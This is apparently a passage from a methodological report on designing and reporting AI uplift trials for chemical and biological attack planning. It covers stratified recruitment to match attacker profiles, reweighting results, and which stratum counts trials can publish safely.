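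These protections work best together. An analyst can register one main mix set by outsiders, then show the full range and the tipping point next to its result. Readers who disagree with that mix can then see whether their own view would change the decision. A mix proposed after unblinding can still be informative if the report labels it as a later addition.

### A precise number for an invented population

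Some critics might prefer an unweighted result with a plain warning that attackers differ from volunteers. An uplift of 0.235 "among attackers" sounds like a measurement, and people who repeat it will probably leave out the assumed shares it depends on. The standard error adds to the problem because it covers only sampling error, yet its presence suggests that the analyst has accounted for the uncertainty. There seems to be little direct evidence on how decision makers read such figures.

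A distribution over mixes doesn't fully solve this problem either. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* tests a reported link between coffee and cancer under a distribution of assumptions about selection bias. The link held up, but other researchers never managed to replicate it, possibly because the original study had several biases at once. Testing an uplift estimate against many mixes could also create too much confidence if the real error came from a different AI model or an unrecorded trait.

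But the unweighted result also reflects a particular mix of people. In that mix, 75 percent have studied science without working at a lab bench, and nobody chose it because it resembled attackers. Readers given only a general warning can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low, or by how much, so they have to adjust it in their heads, where nobody else can check the adjustment.

The size of the trial largely determines which presentation is more misleading. With 160 people, a single reweighted figure implies knowledge that the trial doesn't provide, so the unweighted result with a warning is probably safer. Reporting the unweighted result alongside results for two or three mixes would be better still, in whole percentage points and with their intervals: 16 points for the volunteers, 14 for the novice mix and 24 for the trained mix.

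With 16,000 people and the same success rates, the unweighted result would be the more misleading one. Its interval would run from about 15 to 18 points, and the 10-point difference between the novice and trained mixes would have a standard error of only 1.4 points. A developer who was worried about trained attackers but saw only the 16-point figure would underestimate those attackers' uplift by about 7 points, and the narrow interval would not reflect that error.

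## Recruiting volunteers to match attacker profiles

The constructed trial gives imprecise estimates for both attacker mixes, mainly because only 20 of its 160 volunteers are in stratum A and only 20 are in stratum C. Weighting doesn't add people to those strata, but researchers can recruit more volunteers in both before the trial starts.

### Stratified recruitment

Education researchers have a method for recruiting schools that match a target population. Tipton (2014), in *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis*, starts from a list of every school in that population. An algorithm sorts the schools into strata with similar traits, and each stratum gets places in the trial in proportion to its share of the population. Recruiters rank the schools in each stratum by how close they are to its average, then work down the list until enough have agreed. The resulting sample should resemble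 the population without any weights. The method doesn't require recruiters to choose schools at random, which is useful because random selection is rare in practice. Only 7 of 273 social experiments in one digest chose their sites that way.

Tipton tried the method on a finished trial of a maths program in 73 Texas schools, sorting the state's 1,713 eligible schools into nine strata based on 26 traits. The real trial had no schools from one stratum, a group of small, mostly rural schools with many low-achieving students. Tipton then selected a hypothetical sample, assuming that the first 50 schools approached in every stratum refused. This sample still matched the state better than the real one on most traits. *Improved Generalizability Through Improved Recruitment*, by Tipton and Matlen, describes a real trial in California community colleges with this kind of recruitment plan.

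Without such a plan, researchers tend to recruit whoever is easiest to reach. For *The Convenience of Large Urban School Districts* (2019), Tipton, Spybrook and colleagues asked the leaders of 37 education trials how they had found their schools. About half had relied on existing connections, and many had chosen districts close to their own offices. According to IPR, Northwestern University's policy research institute, only 18 percent of the studies looked at districts with 11 or fewer schools, though these make up 90 percent of districts in the continental United States. An uplift trial that advertises around a university has much the same problem.

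Nobody has a list of attackers to sort, so the strata for an uplift trial have to come from assumed profiles. Adapting the method this way is a proposal, not established practice:

1. Choose two to four strata from the attacker profiles before advertising.
2. Give every applicant a questionnaire and a short practical test that show which stratum they belong to.
3. Set a quota for each stratum, and turn applicants away once it is full.
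4. Advertise wherever people from the unfilled strata are likely to be, such as among laboratory technicians.
5. Randomly assign people to the two arms separately within each stratum.

### Three ways to recruit 160 people

The quotas depend on which attackers the researchers are modeling. The next table gives the standard error of the estimated uplift for three sets of quotas, assuming success rates in each stratum stay the same. The last column is for an attacker population entirely in stratum B.

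| People from A, B and C | Trained mix | Novice mix | Everyone in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 120 and 20 (original trial) | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| 16, 48 and 96 (matches the trained mix) | 0.073 | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| 54, 52 and 54 (nearly equal) | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.137 |

Matching the trained mix removes the need for weights, because the trial's unweighted average is then 0.235. It also cuts the standard error from 12.6 to 7.3 points, and no other way of dividing 160 people among the strata would do noticeably better for that mix. But if the attackers follow the novice mix, this trial is less precise than the original, because it has only 16 people from stratum A.

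Nearly equal strata protect against a wrong guess about the mix. Their standard error is about 17 percent larger than that of quotas matched to the trained mix if that mix is right, but the matched quotas' standard error is about 65 percent larger if the novice mix is right. Since nobody knows the true mix, nearly equal strata seem the better default. The analyst still has to weight the results, but the largest weight under the trained mix falls from 4.8 to 1.8. A sample like the original one would need about 350 people to give the same precision for either mix.

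This protection has a drawback, as the last column shows. Both invented mixes put only 30 percent of attackers in B, so moving places away from B does little harm to the estimates for those mixes. But if every attacker belonged to B, the original sample would be the best of the three. Researchers who are confident that one stratum matters most should give it more places.

Equal strata also help to show whether experience changes uplift at all. *What Can Your Sample Do?*, a paper on education trials, points out that estimating an average effect calls for a different sample than finding out for whom a treatment works best. In the constructed trial, the difference in uplift between the novice and trained mixes has a standard error of 14 points, which equal strata would reduce to 8.5. If uplift were truly 20 points higher for the trained mix, equal strata would raise the chance of a statistically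 significant result from about 30 percent to 65 percent. Recruiting 80 people from A and 80 from C would reduce the standard error to 7 points but would give no result for B.

Deliberately oversampling one kind of person doesn't invalidate a trial's result for a target population if the analysis accounts for it. *Cluster Randomized Trials Designed to Support Generalizable Inferences* (Robertson, Steingrimsson and Dahabreh, 2024) describes a design for trials that oversample certain groups, either to save money or to learn more about those groups. In an uplift trial with quotas, post-stratification corrects for the oversampling.

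### Finding and paying for rare volunteers

In the original trial, one volunteer in eight came from C. If applicants came in the same proportions again, researchers would need about 430 of them to fill 54 places in C and would have to turn away about 270 people from B. Matching the trained mix would take about 770 applicants. Filling 54 places with people whose profile only 2 percent of applicants have would take 2,700 applicants.

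Recruiting numbers like these is feasible for a short study. Gupta and colleagues had more than 2,000 registrations for a planning exercise that lasted a day or two. Recruiting as many people for an eight-week laboratory trial would be much harder, especially if they have full-time jobs. Tipton and colleagues' interviews also suggest that strict criteria make recruitment difficult. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues named cost as a reason for settling for substitutes. One had used law students to study AI in legal work because practicing lawyers' time was too expensive.

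Even so, a smaller trial with better quotas can give more precise estimates than a larger one without them. Suppose recruiting someone from C costs four times as much as recruiting someone from A or B. The original sample then costs as much as 220 people from A or B. For slightly less money, researchers could recruit 36 people from each stratum, or 108 in total. The standard error would be 10.4 points for the trained mix and 10.0 for the novice mix, both lower than in the original trial.

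Offering more money to people in C might fill the quota faster, but it would tie pay to experience. If people in C then gained more from AI, nobody could tell whether their skill or their higher pay was the reason. It seems better to pay everyone the same and spend the extra money on finding people in C.

Pay also affects who applies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* considers using pay to imitate an attacker's motivation, but warns that this could attract people who care mainly about the money and approach the experiment differently. It adds that payments should not be large enough to coerce participants or make them feel indebted.

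### Random assignment within strata

Quotas fix how many people from each stratum are in the trial, but not how many are in each arm. If a trial has only four people from stratum C and randomly assigns all 160 participants to two arms of 80 without regard to stratum, there is a 12 percent chance that one arm gets none of the four. Researchers can prevent this by randomizing within each stratum in small blocks, for example groups of four in which two people get AI and two don't.

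Hong and colleagues stratified their random assignment only by whether participants preferred the morning or the afternoon session. They did this only because the two arms worked in separate rooms and each session needed enough space. The arms turned out to be similar in background, but the procedure didn't guarantee it. The team couldn't have used its background survey to stratify, because participants filled it in at the fifth session. A trial meant for reweighting has to collect background information at sign-up.

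Some practitioners in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested stratifying volunteers by prior experience with AI, while others suggested measuring that experience and filtering applicants by it. Filtering makes the group more uniform, but if some attackers have the excluded level of skill, no volunteers will represent them. Stratifying therefore seems preferable when there are enough volunteers.

Researchers could also assign unequal numbers of participants to the two arms. *Optimal Treatment Allocations Accounting for Population Differences* (2025) derives the best split for a trial whose target population differs from its participants, and allows the split to vary with participants' traits. The gain would be tiny here. In stratum C, assigning 30 people to the internet arm and 24 to the AI arm, instead of 27 to each, would reduce the variance by about 1 percent.

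### The Amazon and Nemesys study

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights published the closest existing example of recruiting to an attacker profile. They set minimum and maximum education levels for each of four kinds of weapon and checked every applicant by hand.

| Domain | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished degree in chemistry or a related field |
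| Biological | One college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics | An unfinished degree in biology or a related field |
| Radiological | One college-level course that covers radiation | An unfinished degree in physics or a related field, with relevant courses |
| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science |

In the chemical and biological domains, equivalent experience from work or a hobby could replace the unfinished degree. Some courses, such as those in anatomy, nutrition or ecology, didn't count towards the biological minimum.

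Within each domain, the researchers divided participants into three groups and tried to give each group a similar range of prior experience with LLMs. The first group wrote an attack plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. The other two groups came for only one day, and one wrote a plan without AI while the other wrote a plan with it. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which involved AI.

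This design gives two measures. *Generative uplift* compares plans written with AI from the start to all the first-day plans written without it. *Revisionist uplift* compares the first group's revised plans to their originals. Revisionist uplift is weaker evidence about AI because no group revised its plans without AI. Participants had four more hours on the second day and might have improved their plans using the internet alone.

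Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if scores on both measures rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological domain met this test. They conclude that uplift depends on the domain, but the participants also differed between domains, because the researchers assigned people according to what they already knew. The nuclear tasks also had no minimum education requirement. Some of the difference in uplift between domains could therefore be due to who did the tasks.

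The main limitation for reweighting is that each domain covers a single band of education, roughly stratum B. This design is efficient if all the attackers of concern are in that band. Putting all 160 people from the constructed trial in B would reduce the standard error for such attackers to 7.8 points. But the study gives no basis for estimating uplift under the trained mix. The registration survey included a question about prior LLM use, so an analyst with the individual records could reweight by that.

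### Background and role-play

Gupta and colleagues had participants play fictional attackers, or personas, and write their plans in the first person as those attackers. They based the personas on real cases and described each in about one page. In the three domains with a $7,500 budget, the attacker was a man from the "incel" (involuntary celibate) movement. The researchers judged that ideology implausible for the nuclear scenario, so its attacker was a smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and a $75,000 budget.

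An eligibility rule selects people who already have a trait, so a participant with one college biology course knows about as much biology as an attacker with one such course. A persona is a role that participants pretend to fill. It can set the goal and the budget, which makes the task more like an attacker's, but it can't give participants a grievance, a fear of arrest, the will to continue for months, or ten years of laboratory experience.

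The persona may still help experts compare results, since participants without one might plan for very different goals. But everyone in a domain received the same persona, so the study can't show whether it changed the uplift. Researchers could test this by giving the persona to a random half of each arm. Until someone runs that test, an analyst shouldn't treat participants with a persona as closer to attackers in motive than those without one.

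Role-play couldn't give participants the weeks or months that a real attacker might have. Gupta and colleagues therefore told the experts scoring the plans not to mark one down for brief bullet points if they were fairly sure its writer could have added detail with more time. This seems a reasonable way to allow for limited writing time, but the experts can't know what a participant would have learned in another month.

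### Traits that researchers should not recruit for

Some attacker traits, such as education, bench experience and skill with AI, are harmless to ask about. Recruiting people for their violent beliefs would match attackers more closely, but it could also give dangerous people practice, and an ethics board would be right to refuse it. Questions about extremist sympathies would also probably get few honest answers.

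Skilled volunteers raise a milder version of the same concern. A list of people with laboratory skill, AI skill and plenty of free time could be useful to a group that wanted to recruit them. Researchers can reduce this risk by storing names separately from the results and collecting only the traits they plan to use. The tasks also have to be harmless, because quotas for experienced people bring in those who could do the most with a dangerous task. The Active Site trial, for example, used a harmless virus.

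Because of these limits, recruiters can match volunteers to attackers on skill but never on intent, so the analyst still needs an assumption about how intent affects uplift.

### Whether the sample has to be representative

The Los Alamos researchers doubt that a truly representative sample is possible, but they don't think this invalidates uplift studies. They want the studies to explain how AI helps different kinds of people, not to establish that uplift occurs in one population and not in another.

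Someone who wants a figure for attackers can reply that the trial needs enough people with each profile and a record of their traits, but not a representative sample, because the share of attackers with each profile can be applied afterwards. The nearly equal strata in the constructed trial represent neither mix, yet they give good estimates for both. On this view, the useful test is whether each attacker profile has enough volunteers in both arms, not whether the volunteers as a group are "like attackers".

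The reply is right about the traits that define the strata, but it doesn't cover differences within them. Researchers might fill the quota for C with graduate students, while most attackers with bench experience are former technicians. Tipton discusses a similar problem with schools that refuse to take part, and notes that their absence causes bias only if the traits that set them apart also change the effect. Suppose that the graduate students gain 30 points from AI and the technicians would gain 20. The estimate for the trained mix is then 6 points too high (0.60 × 0.10), however many students the trial enrolls. Better quotas narrow the interval around this biased estimate, which makes the interval more likely to exclude the true value.

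Recruiting each stratum from several sources would help, because the analyst could compare uplift between them. But if C had 27people from universities and 27 from technical jobs, the difference in uplift would have a standard error of about 25 points, so the analyst could detect only a very large difference.

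## What a trial must publish for others to reweight it

If a trial's report gives only averages, outsiders can't reweight the results, even if the trial recruited every kind of volunteer they need. To apply their own attacker mix, they need the number of participants and successes in each arm for every stratum. For the constructed trial, which has three strata, that is twelve numbers. Stratum A has 10 participants in each arm, with 2 successes without AI and 3 with it; stratum B has 60 in each arm, with 24 successes without AI and 33 with it; and stratum C has 10 in each arm, with 5 successes without AI and 8 with it.

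These counts are enough to compute the uplift and its standard error for any mix of the three strata, as well as the leave-one-out checks and tipping points. In stratum C, for example, success rates of 50 and 80 percent in two groups of ten people give an uplift with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10, or 0.041.

Scores take a little more space to report. Gupta and colleagues had experts rate the accuracy and completeness of each part of an attack plan on an 11-point scale. For an outcome like that, a trial must publish the number of people, their average score and the standard deviation for each stratum in each arm. Reweighting quantiles requires the individual scores, or at least the number of people at each score.

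### Why separate tables are not enough

Suppose the report of the constructed trial had one table of participants' traits and another of results by arm. Readers would know that the strata make up 12.5, 75 and 12.5 percent of the sample, and that 31 of 80 people succeeded without AI and 44 of 80 with it, an overall uplift of 0.1625. That overall figure is consistent with stratum uplifts of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, but also with an uplift of 0.1625 in every stratum, apart from rounding to whole people. Reweighting to the trained mix gives an uplift of 0.235 in the first case and 0.1625 in the second.

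Swapping the uplifts of A and C would also leave both tables unchanged. If 5 of 10 people in A and 6 of 10 in C had succeeded with AI, the total would still be 44, but the uplift for the trained mix would be 0.135.

Results broken down by one trait at a time can also be too little for reweighting. Suppose half of the volunteers have bench skill, half have AI skill, and the four combinations are equally common. AI might add 10 points for people with neither skill, 20 for people with one and 30 for people with both. Or it might add 20, 10 and 40 points, respectively. In both cases, separate tables for bench skill and AI skill would each show an uplift of 15 points for people without the skill and 25 for people with it. But the uplift for attackers with both skills would be 30 points in the first case and 40 in the second.

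Publishing counts for every combination of traits becomes impractical as the number of traits grows. Ten traits with two levels each make 1,024 strata. With four counts per stratum, that is 4,096 counts for 160 people. A file with one row per participant is shorter and more useful.

### What developers and researchers have published

The Active Site trial's report is one of the most open in the field, so it shows how far current practice is from allowing others to reweight results.

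| What an analyst needs | What Hong and colleagues' article provides |
|---|---|
| Eligibility rules, AI models and control conditions | Yes, in detail |
| Participants by trait and arm | Yes, one trait at a time |
| Participants by combination of traits | No |
| Successes by arm | Yes, for every task |
| Successes by trait and arm | No counts, only odds ratios for cell culture |
| Analysis plan and code | Yes, both public |
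| Individual records | Not listed in the data statement |

The data statement in the article by Hong and colleagues lists the registration appendix and the analysis plan. A separate statement links to a code repository with instructions for reproducing the analyses, but doesn't specify whether the repository includes participants' records. An analyst who wants to reweight the trial should check the repository for those records before asking the team.

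Without those records, readers cannot calculate the uplift among graduates. The article reports how many participants had a bachelor's or master's degree (seven in the internet arm and 15 in the AI arm) and how many succeeded in cell culture (42 of 76 and 53 of 77), but not how many of the graduates succeeded. All seven graduates in the internet arm could have succeeded and all 15 in the AI arm failed, or the reverse, so the uplift among graduates could be anything from −100 to +100 percentage points. Publishing the number of graduates who succeeded in each arm would let readers calculate their uplift in the trial.

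AI developers appear to disclose less. Paskov and colleagues write that published uplift results often omit key details of method because of safety concerns, and give Anthropic as an example. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that Anthropic's report on Claude 4 describes a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring and planning bioweapons, and warns that such a trial may be less valuable if outsiders can't examine its methods. The Claude 4 report dates from 2025, so newer reports may disclose more.

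### What the standards ask for

STREAM, published in August 2025, is mainly about benchmarks, which test an AI model on a fixed set of questions. It covers uplift studies only in an appendix of preliminary guidance. Under the main checklist, a benchmark report that compares the model with people should describe those people, how the developer recruited them and how they performed. Reports should also state which results would have disproved the developer's conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand. They don't have to break down results by education or experience.

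*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out five principles and 33 guidelines, drawing on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Under its principle on external validity, each study should state the population, task, organizational setting and AI system to which its findings apply, and what further evidence would be needed to extend them.

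A statement of scope discourages people from applying a result too widely, but it doesn't help them adjust the result for a different population. A report could correctly restrict its conclusions to novices around one university and still omit the counts needed to estimate the uplift for a different mix of novices.

The same framework sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. The constructed trial's overall uplift has a P value of about 0.03, so it would miss that threshold, as would the uplift in every stratum. Teams should publish stratum counts whether or not the results are significant, because a table limited to significant strata would usually be empty in a trial of this size.

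Research cited in the framework also gives a reason to release code with the counts. It found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

### Privacy in small groups

Publishing results for small strata can reveal how individuals did. If a report says that both AI users in a stratum succeeded, anyone who knows that a colleague was one of them also knows that the colleague succeeded. In the Active Site trial, only one participant had attended college for less than a year, so a success count for that group would be one person's result.

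The simplest protection is to merge small groups, but which ones to merge depends on the attackers of interest:

| Strata in the published table | Trained mix | Novice mix |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separately | 0.235 | 0.135 |
| A and B merged | 0.237 | 0.159 |
| B and C merged | 0.164 | 0.129 |

Merging A and B introduces almost no error in the estimate for the trained mix but shifts the estimate for the novice mix by more than 2 points. Merging B and C does the reverse. The trial team has the full data, so it can calculate these errors for a few plausible mixes and choose the merger that keeps them smallest. Hiding a single cell doesn't work if the report also gives the totals, because readers can recover the missing count by subtraction.

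The trial team can also release synthetic data, which are invented records that resemble the real ones but don't belong to anybody. In an example from the ODISSEI Social Data Science team, synthetic records of age and paracetamol use have similar ranges to the real ones, and the same analysis code runs on both. But the method used there removes, by design, the relation between age and paracetamol use.

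Reweighting depends on how the success rate in each arm varies with experience. If synthetic records kept the success rate in each arm but removed its relation to experience, every attacker mix would give an uplift of about 0.16. If they also removed the relation between AI access and success, the uplift would be about zero. Such records are still useful for writing and testing code, which the trial team can then run on the real records. More elaborate synthetic data could preserve the results for each stratum, but a table of counts would do that more simply.

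Controlled access preserves all the detail in the trial records. Vivli, a platform for sharing clinical trial data, requires researchers to submit a proposal and agree to terms of use. It then publishes the lead researcher's name, funding sources and conflicts of interest, along with a plain-language summary of the project. An uplift trial could use a similar system and keep the records on a secure computer. The main drawback is delay. A government analyst might also not want a published summary to reveal which attackers the government worries about.

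### Running outsiders' weights

The trial team could instead keep the records and calculate results for anyone who sends in an attacker mix. Outsiders could then reweight by traits that would be too revealing to publish. Along with the uplift, the team should return its standard error and the effective sample size in each arm, because otherwise outsiders couldn't tell if an estimate depended on two people.

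This gives less privacy than it seems to. In the constructed trial, the results for the volunteers' own mix, the novice mix and the trained mix are weighted averages of the same three stratum uplifts, so a reader has three equations with three unknowns:

0.125 × A + 0.75 × B + 0.125 × C = 0.1625

0.60 × A + 0.30 × B + 0.10 × C = 0.135

0.10 × A + 0.30 × B + 0.60 × C = 0.235

The only solution is 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. Rounding the three results to whole percentage points barely hides the uplifts, because the solution is then 0.11, 0.14 and 0.31. A team that answers three such requests has in effect published its stratum uplifts. If it also gives the success rate in each arm, readers can work out the counts. To prevent this, the team would have to limit the number of requests or refuse mixes that put a lot of weight on a few people.

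Publishing the counts seems better for a trial with three strata that each have a reasonable number of participants. Applying weights that outsiders supply makes more sense when there are many traits, or when the outsiders want to register their mix of attackers before anyone knows the results.

### Hazardous details and trade secrets

Paskov and colleagues report that many uplift studies take place under security constraints or commercial confidentiality. Neither is usually a good reason to withhold stratum counts. An attacker can't learn how to do a task from the number of people with bench experience who completed it. The danger is mostly in the instructions, the conversations with the AI model and the plans that participants wrote. An analyst can calculate weights without any of these.

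Results for each step are harder to publish safely, because they could show an attacker where AI helps most. A team could publish counts for the whole task and keep the step results private. Outsiders could then reweight the overall result, but they couldn't tell whether trained attackers gain most at the start or at the end. If the team also hides what the task was, outsiders can't judge the transport formula's assumption that success at it resembles success at the attacker's task.

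Developers may also want to hide the exact model version or its safeguards. Readers can still reweight the results without this information, but they can't tell whether the reweighted result applies to the model attackers can use.

One solution is to write two reports. STREAM recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of the public version, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that party. For a reweighted result, the statement should confirm the stratum counts, the attacker mix and when the developer fixed that mix. Public readers would still have to trust the institute's choice of mixes, since they couldn't try their own.

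Active Site had a panel of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the ethical risks of publishing, and the panel authorized publication. A panel like this could also decide which counts to release. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on Active Site's panel, so a developer that wants to avoid doubts about its motives might prefer a more independent group.

### Working from published averages

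When a trial publishes only the size of each stratum and the total successes in each arm, an analyst can still calculate bounds on the reweighted uplift. Uplift under the trained mix is highest if as many of the 44 successes with AI as possible were in stratum C, then in A, and all 31 successes without AI were in B. The weighted success rates are then 82 percent with AI and 15.5 percent without, an uplift of 66.5 points. The opposite arrangement gives the lower bound of −53.5 points.

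If we assume that AI didn't lower the success rate in any stratum, the range narrows to between 6.5 and 63 points. The lower bound applies if all 13 extra successes were in B, and the upper bound if ten were in C and three in A. That range is still too wide for most decisions, and it doesn't include sampling error. The balancing methods don't help, because they need individual records for the volunteers.

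Published odds ratios allow a rougher calculation that gives a single answer. In the Active Site trial, each standard deviation of biology experience multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by 1.21 in the internet arm and 0.82 in the AI arm. These figures give the earlier estimates of about 22 points of uplift at one standard deviation below average experience and 4 or 5 points at one above. Those positions are scores of about 0 and 9 on the 30-point experience scale.

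A population with 80 percent of people at the lower score and 20 percent at the higher one would then gain about 19 points from AI. With the shares reversed, the gain would be about 8 points, or −3 and 16 points at the two ends of the published 95 percent interval for the factor by which experience changes AI's odds ratio. The formula would also give someone with a score of 25 an uplift of −26 points, although the trial excluded people with much laboratory experience. An analyst could use this calculation to decide whether to request the records, but shouldn't present it as a result for attackers.

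Counts would be much more useful if several trials published them in the same format. Active Site has suggested extending its method to people at other skill levels, such as doctoral students. If such a trial used the same tasks and AI models, an analyst could add its participants to the original data as new strata. If the trials published only overall averages, nobody could tell whether their results differed because of who took part or because of something else.

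### A reporting checklist

The following list is a proposal; no existing standard contains it. The third item matters most, because outsiders can't reweight the trial without it.

1. The eligibility rules, the places where the team recruited, and the number of people who applied, joined and dropped out.
2. The definition of each stratum, the questions or tests that placed people in it, and the date of those tests relative to random assignment.
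3. The number of participants and successes in each stratum and arm, including zeros and people whose traits are unknown. For scores, the average and standard deviation as well.
4. The same counts for combinations of the most important traits, or individual records under controlled access.
5. The number of dropouts in each stratum and arm, and whether the analysis counts them as failures.
6. The AI models, safeguards, training, time, pay and other tools that each arm had.
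7. The definition of success, with the date of and reason for any change to it.
8. The analysis plan and code, with synthetic records for testing the code.
9. The attacker profiles that no volunteer resembles.
10. For any reweighted result, the attacker mix, its source and its registration date, together with the unweighted result, the results for other mixes and the effective sample size in each arm.
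11. A list of what the team has withheld, the reason, who holds it and how to request access.
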